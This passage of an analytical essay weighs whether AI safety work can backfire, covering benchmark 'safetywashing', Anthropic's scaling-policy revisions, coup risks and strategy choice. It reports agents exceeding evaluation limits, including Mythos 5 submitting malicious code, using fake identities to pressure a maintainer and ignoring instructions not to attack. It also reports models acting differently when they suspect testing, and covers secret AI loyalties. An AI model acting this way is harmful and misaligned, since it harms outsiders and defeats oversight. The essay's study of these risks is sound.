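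RLHF might also do harm by hiding problems. It rewards answers that people like, which may not be true or safe, so a model can learn to look better than it is. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a customer or regulator who sees only the finished product.

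### Which safety scores measure safety?

Developers often cite scores on standard tests as evidence of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether those scores measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can build a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

The researchers took 26 chat models and combined their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. For comparison, the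 tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Supervising AI on very hard questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
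| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ | −37% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. They found it hard to predict which tests would. More capable models scored better on knowledge of ethics, for instance, but were more prone to flatter users.

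A high correlation suggests that a property, even an important one, will improve anyway as developers build better models, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. By itself, this means only that some safety research helps less than its supporters hope. Such research would do harm if money meant for safety sped up capabilities instead, or if people trusted a dangerous model because it scored well, but the study measured neither effect.

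Comparisons between models can also understate the effect of a safety method on a single model. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models. But part of the Brier score measures accuracy itself. When Ren and colleagues used a measure without that part, the correlation fell to 20%. A researcher could therefore make a model much better at judging its own reliability without making it more capable.

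The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work supports the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. GPQA, a benchmark presented as useful for research on supervising AI, became a standard measure of capability. "The MASK Benchmark" (Ren et al., 2025) tests whether models will make statements that contradict their own beliefs when pressured. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A year later, a test in Britain gave a much more striking example of the same gap between knowledge and behaviour.

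### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents targeted real people instead. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

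Several choices made this possible. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the description was correct.

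Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

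The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result. But it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects outside the test, and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse. AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving agents internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task as intended.

Other tests have affected outsiders by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

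AISI's test did produce useful knowledge. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools and no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models, out of six, showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

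So far the test seems to have done more good than harm, since it exposed a serious flaw and caused no known damage. But the researchers reproduced the behaviour offline, so AISI could probably have discovered much of this without endangering outsiders. The same mistake would also be far more dangerous with a more capable model.

Tests could do more harm by giving false reassurance. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 behaved much better in the recreated situation, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested for alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If developers mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour everywhere, they may release a dangerous model they would otherwise have held back. In one of the race models, a mistaken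 test result was enough to end a period of restraint.

### Does preventing small failures make the large one worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling eventually, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

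1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will occur. For this purpose, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Common decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

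It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

An invented example shows how much depends on failure being certain. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of damage, a failure in the second year two units, and so on. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure, depending on how long the danger lasts. The danger might end because people solve alignment or stop building more powerful AI.

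| Yearly chance of failure | Danger lasts 10 years | Danger lasts 20 years | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 50 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain, and every improvement in safety increases the expected damage. If the danger lasts ten years, every improvement helps. If it lasts 20 years, cutting the yearly risk from 20% to 10% backfires, but cutting it to 2% helps. Weak safety measures are therefore the most likely to backfire in this way.

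Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt "optimists", who expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve, while doing damage takes no precision. And even if AI improved defences as fast as it increased the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a disaster is certain whatever people do, especially if people can stop making AI more powerful.

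Another response is to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures have the same weaknesses and may delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they concede that some measures would both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell. Using them could be a great idea even though she would fall from higher up.

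The premises also concern only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though this makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly. They respond to this objection that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and that making AI look safe might attract money and make the final disaster happen sooner. They accept that the overall effect is then complicated.

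The argument seems weakest here. An AI disaster might not end AI development the way the climber's first fall ends her climb. Preventing an early disaster makes a later one worse only if the early one would have made people stop or become much more careful. Leaving out safety measures on purpose would mean letting an AI kill at least 10,000 people in the hope that others would react that way.

A much smaller failure can also serve as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet Amodei cited it when he called for slower progress. Tests and monitoring that reveal small failures early can make people cautious before AI becomes more powerful. Limits on compute or capability can also keep AI from becoming powerful enough to do the worst damage. The argument that safety work backfires applies best to patches that stop a visible failure without fixing its cause, so that developers feel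 safe enough to go on. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers who accept their conclusion might consider restrictions on hardware or bans on some AI research, which would stop AI from advancing instead of letting it advance without safety measures.

### Whom should an AI obey?

Even a complete solution to alignment could be dangerous if, as Barak fears, AIs serving as officials never refuse an order. People can stop a coup by refusing orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

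Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone in charge of an AI project could give the system a secret loyalty that no test detects and that takes effect only after an army has adopted the system. A few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain an advantage over everyone else.

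Alignment research makes these plans easier because a plotter needs AI that follows orders reliably. Mythos 5 sometimes disregarded an explicit instruction not to attack, and few people would rely on such a model to carry out a coup. Unreliability therefore gives the public some protection from the AI's owners, but the protection is poor because the same unreliability could let the AI escape everyone's control. People will still want alignment research if they think loss of control is likely, but they have more reason to worry about obedient AI if they think it very unlikely.

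The danger also depends on what developers align AI to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set rules against using AI for a coup, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several groups access to the strongest ones. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Detecting secret loyalties is a safety research problem, so stopping that research would remove one defence against a coup.

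A model that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are legitimate. If its judgement is bad, it might also resist people trying to correct it. Developers could reduce this risk by training it to refuse to take part in a coup but never to prevent anyone from shutting it down or retraining it. Whoever controls the retraining could then remove the refusal, so a company that wanted this protection to last would also have to make sure that nobody, including its chief executive, could retrain the model alone.

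## Can a strategy be made less harmful in the wrong scenario?

A company that stops too early wastes its lead, and a government that maintains a pause for too long may need frightening powers to enforce it. Both would do less harm with a conditional strategy, in which they commit in advance to act only if a stated sign appears that the measure is needed. A condition that works reduces *L*, the loss outside the favoured scenario, much as the option to resume does in Irving's version of a unilateral stop.

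### Thresholds, reciprocal promises and expiry dates

A capability threshold ties safeguards to what a model can do. A developer might promise strict security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and ordinary security until then. This limits the harm of acting too early, because the developer doesn't give up its lead over competitors to protect models that turn out harmless. But the threshold works only if a test reveals the ability before anyone misuses it, the developer has enough time to respond, and someone can make it halt if the safeguards aren't ready. If new safeguards take a year to build and the test gives four months' warning, the developer must either halt for eight months or go on without them.

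A reciprocal promise binds a developer only if its rivals act too, so a careful company can't lose the lead by keeping its word. Irving warned that the evidence about rivals can be ambiguous. Such promises can also leave everybody waiting. If two labs each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. Treaties often avoid this by taking effect on a single date, after enough countries have ratified them. AI companies would need a government or an auditor to do something similar.

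Expiry dates and scheduled reviews both guard against a rule that outlives its purpose. If the people in charge can't agree on whether to keep a measure, it ends if it has an expiry date and stays in force if it has only a review. An expiry date is therefore reasonable for a licensing law whose main danger is that it entrenches large companies. It is a poor choice for a global pause, where Stein-Perlman's gradually rising ceiling would be safer than a sudden end. A review needs people with fresh evidence and the authority to act on it.

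### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of conditional commitments so far. Its first version defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. It said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in the PC Gamer article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

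Anthropic (2026) has since said it hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and competitors to act as well.

The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Main changes |
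|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows up to six months between full evaluations instead of three, and widens the exception |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring the current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
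| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause, and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause, and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |

The exception matters most for judging what Anthropic later gave up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. At first it covered cases such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The promise now in effect depended on other developers taking similar precautions, though many people still took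 it to be unconditional.

### How the thresholds worked in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The policy worked roughly as intended here. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to misuse for weapons without something like it (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Habryka replied that people could still get around the safeguards of basically any model with about ten hours' work, which he considered a small obstacle for anyone building a biological weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours on the question.

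The threshold was much less useful as an alarm. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. More powerful models are available before such trials finish. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where they can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. A company that paused there would have little evidence to persuade others to pause too.

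Anthropic also had trouble leaving itself time to react. Its first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of tests wasn't designed to establish this margin, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. The company also finished one round of evaluations three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

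Nobody outside Anthropic could make it declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, since finding that they had them could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Attaching severe consequences to a threshold can distort the measurements used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

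One threshold concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The timing looks bad, though Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year.

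### What Anthropic dropped, and why

The company's main reason for version 3.0 was the familiar argument that if one developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports.

Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". And it had expected governments to do more by the time models became this capable.

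The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing safeguards stay in the first group, while protection against theft by states moves to the second. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

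Some reciprocal promises remain, but they will seldom require a delay. Anthropic says it will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, which is unlikely to last more than a few months. It says it will also delay to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that theirs is safe. A single competitor that can't make this case would release Anthropic from the second promise. Karnofsky agrees that the promises mostly signal intentions, because companies know so little about one another's safeguards.

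### Does a promise that lapses do harm?

Breaking a promise does damage mainly when people have given something up because they believed it. Suppose a company's promise would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if kept. Legislators think there is an 80% chance that the company will keep it, so they expect a reduction of 2.4 points and shelve a law that would have lowered the risk by 1 point. If the true chance is only 20%, the promise lowers the risk by an average of 0.6 points, which is less than the law would have, so it has backfired. Even this unreliable promise would have been worth having if it had not displaced the law.

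There is good evidence that people believed Anthropic's promise. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic wrote in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recounts this exchange and argues that Anthropic benefited from people believing the promise. He thinks many people who feared AI accepted the company's work as a compromise because it had promised to stop if it couldn't meet its conditions.

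The wording encouraged this. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay AI "if needed", with no mention of what rivals did. The policy always allowed for revision, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. So the charge of false assurance seems fair. It is harder to say how much harm the assurance did, because nobody has counted the employees, investors or critics who would have acted differently without it.

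The evidence that the promise displaced laws is weaker. Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause lacked a coherent policy and that scaling policies were the concrete first step. If campaigners took that advice, they may have put less effort into winning stricter laws. Max Tegmark says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

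But legislators did turn parts of these policies into law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for example, require published safety plans. California's legislature also passed the stricter SB 1047 a year after Anthropic's policy appeared, so voluntary promises hadn't satisfied legislators there. No law has copied the promise to pause. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, which suggests dropping the promise has made such a law less likely.

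Keeping the promise could have been worse than breaking it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate how much danger it was adding. They prefer that Anthropic admitted the problem openly, but they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without adding new safeguards. Mowshowitz also thinks honesty was the better choice, though he says the broken promise will make future agreements harder.

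He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training in November 2026 is a small step in that direction. Anthropic chose the delay without having formally promised to pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But without such a promise, outsiders had no way to insist on the delay.

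### Comparing three strategies

Conditions help only if people know what to do when the sign appears. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three broad strategies in different futures. In cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and use AI for defence. In strategic advantage, America or a group of allies takes control of its labs and races to build aligned AI first. In a global moratorium, countries halt or slow frontier development to buy time.

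They judged each strategy first by whether it prevents extinction and other terrible futures, and then by whether it avoids locking in bad values and leaves room for moral progress. They varied how hard alignment is and how long it takes to build AI that can do any economically or scientifically important job a remote worker can. The table simplifies their conclusions.

| Time until such AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
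|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Martin and colleagues treat cooperative development as the default where it can work, partly because countries could switch from it to either of the other two strategies. Switching away from strategic advantage is much harder, since racing destroys the trust that a treaty needs. Countries could move from a moratorium to cooperative development, but possibly with a compute overhang.

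Martin and colleagues based these rankings on judgement, after reviewing the literature and talking to experts. They didn't calculate how much better the preferred strategy is in each case. They assumed that all three strategies are feasible and that readers start with no preference between them, which they admit is unrealistic. They consider cooperative development the easiest to enact in practice and a moratorium the hardest. Yet if such AI arrives as early as 2027, they find a moratorium attractive even with easy alignment, although it is the strategy governments are least likely to adopt.

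Readers also can't use the comparison to choose a strategy unless they know which future they are in, and nobody knows that. A strategy that is best in the most likely future may be disastrous in another.

### Expected value and regret

The break-even formula applies to a single strategy, so choosing among several requires another method. One is to multiply a strategy's result in each scenario by that scenario's probability, add up the products, and pick the strategy with the highest total. Another is to compare regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a scenario and what the best strategy for that scenario would have achieved. A cautious planner might choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities.

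All the numbers in this table are made up. Results are reductions in catastrophic risk, in percentage points, compared with doing nothing. The expected values assume probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for the three scenarios, from left to right.

| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast progress, easy alignment | Fast progress, very hard alignment | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
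| Cooperative development | 6 | 1 | 1 | **3.5** | 9 |
| Strategic advantage | −4 | 6 | −6 | −1.4 | 16 |
| Moratorium | 1 | −2 | 10 | 1.9 | **8** |

Cooperative development has the highest expected value. But if progress is fast and alignment is very hard, it gains 1 point when a moratorium would have gained 10, a regret of 9. The moratorium's largest regret is 8, so the cautious planner chooses the moratorium. The two methods would agree if that scenario's probability exceeded 32% and the other two scenarios kept the same relative probabilities, because the moratorium would then also have the higher expected value.

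Comparing strategies by their largest regret can change the planner's choice when a bad option is added. Suppose somebody proposes a reckless fourth strategy that gains 10 points in the middle scenario and loses 10 in each of the others. This raises the moratorium's largest regret to 12 while cooperative development's stays at 9, so the planner switches to cooperative development, even though regret and expected value both reject the new strategy. Expected value avoids this problem but depends on probabilities that experts dispute. A planner who uses both methods can at least see whether a choice depends on confidence about which scenario will occur.

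Planners can also hedge by splitting their effort between strategies. If an even split between cooperative development and a moratorium produced half of each result, the largest regret would fall to 6.5 and the expected value would be 2.7. But some strategies undermine each other, as when resignations help one of Plans A and C and damage the other.

A conditional strategy could do even better. Suppose countries begin with cooperative development and switch to a moratorium if tests show that alignment is very hard. If the tests detect this in time in half of the cases where alignment is very hard, and never raise a false alarm, the expected value rises to 4.4 and the largest regret falls to 5. If they also raise false alarms in 10% of the cases where alignment is not very hard, the figures are 4.1 and 5.3. These estimates assume that switching causes no losses and that governments act on the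 results, and Anthropic's experience gives reason to doubt that the evidence would be clear enough.

### When to bet on one future

People who work on AI safety face a similar choice about which timelines to focus on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains that the right way to compare timelines is to multiply the probability of each by its leverage, the good that the effort would do if that timeline turned out to be correct. Short timelines therefore don't automatically deserve more effort just because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared.

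Leverage is the product of two factors. For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, it is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. For someone trying to improve that future, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups, it is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

Forethought considers worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two people estimated how good the future would be in each, assuming no AI takeover, and both rated the 2035 world highest. A tiny group would be more likely to seize power in the 2027 world, and authoritarian countries would have more influence in the 2045 world. By these estimates, preventing an AI takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. A researcher's work would therefore do more good in the 2027 world only if it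 could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more there than in the 2035 world.

Suppose someone could lower the risk by 1.6 points in the 2027 world and by 1 point in the 2035 world, where success is worth 30% more. Their leverage is higher in 2027, at 1.6 against 1.3. But if they think 2027 has a 30% chance and 2035 has a 40% chance, they should prepare for 2035, because leverage multiplied by probability is 0.52 for 2035 and 0.48 for 2027.

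The estimates are fragile. One person rated the 2027 future almost five times as highly as the other did, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or guesses made on another day, could have put 2027 first. Its more useful finding is that the best timeline to plan for depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field should focus on short timelines, because they can start at once. It suggests that donors lean towards 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well, and that people trying to improve a future without a takeover tentatively plan for 2045.

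Preparing for a single future is easiest to justify when being wrong wastes only some effort. Researchers who prepare for advanced AI by 2027 can work on other problems if it takes longer. But some long-term work, such as building a strong AI safety field in China, can't wait until the timing is clear, so it makes sense for a movement as a whole to prepare for several timelines even if each member specialises in one.

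A government that bets on strategic advantage risks much more. Martin and colleagues warn that if timelines are long, starting the race early speeds up AI development and worsens rivalry without securing an advantage any sooner. Moving the government's staff to another project wouldn't undo that mistake, because its rivals would already be racing too.
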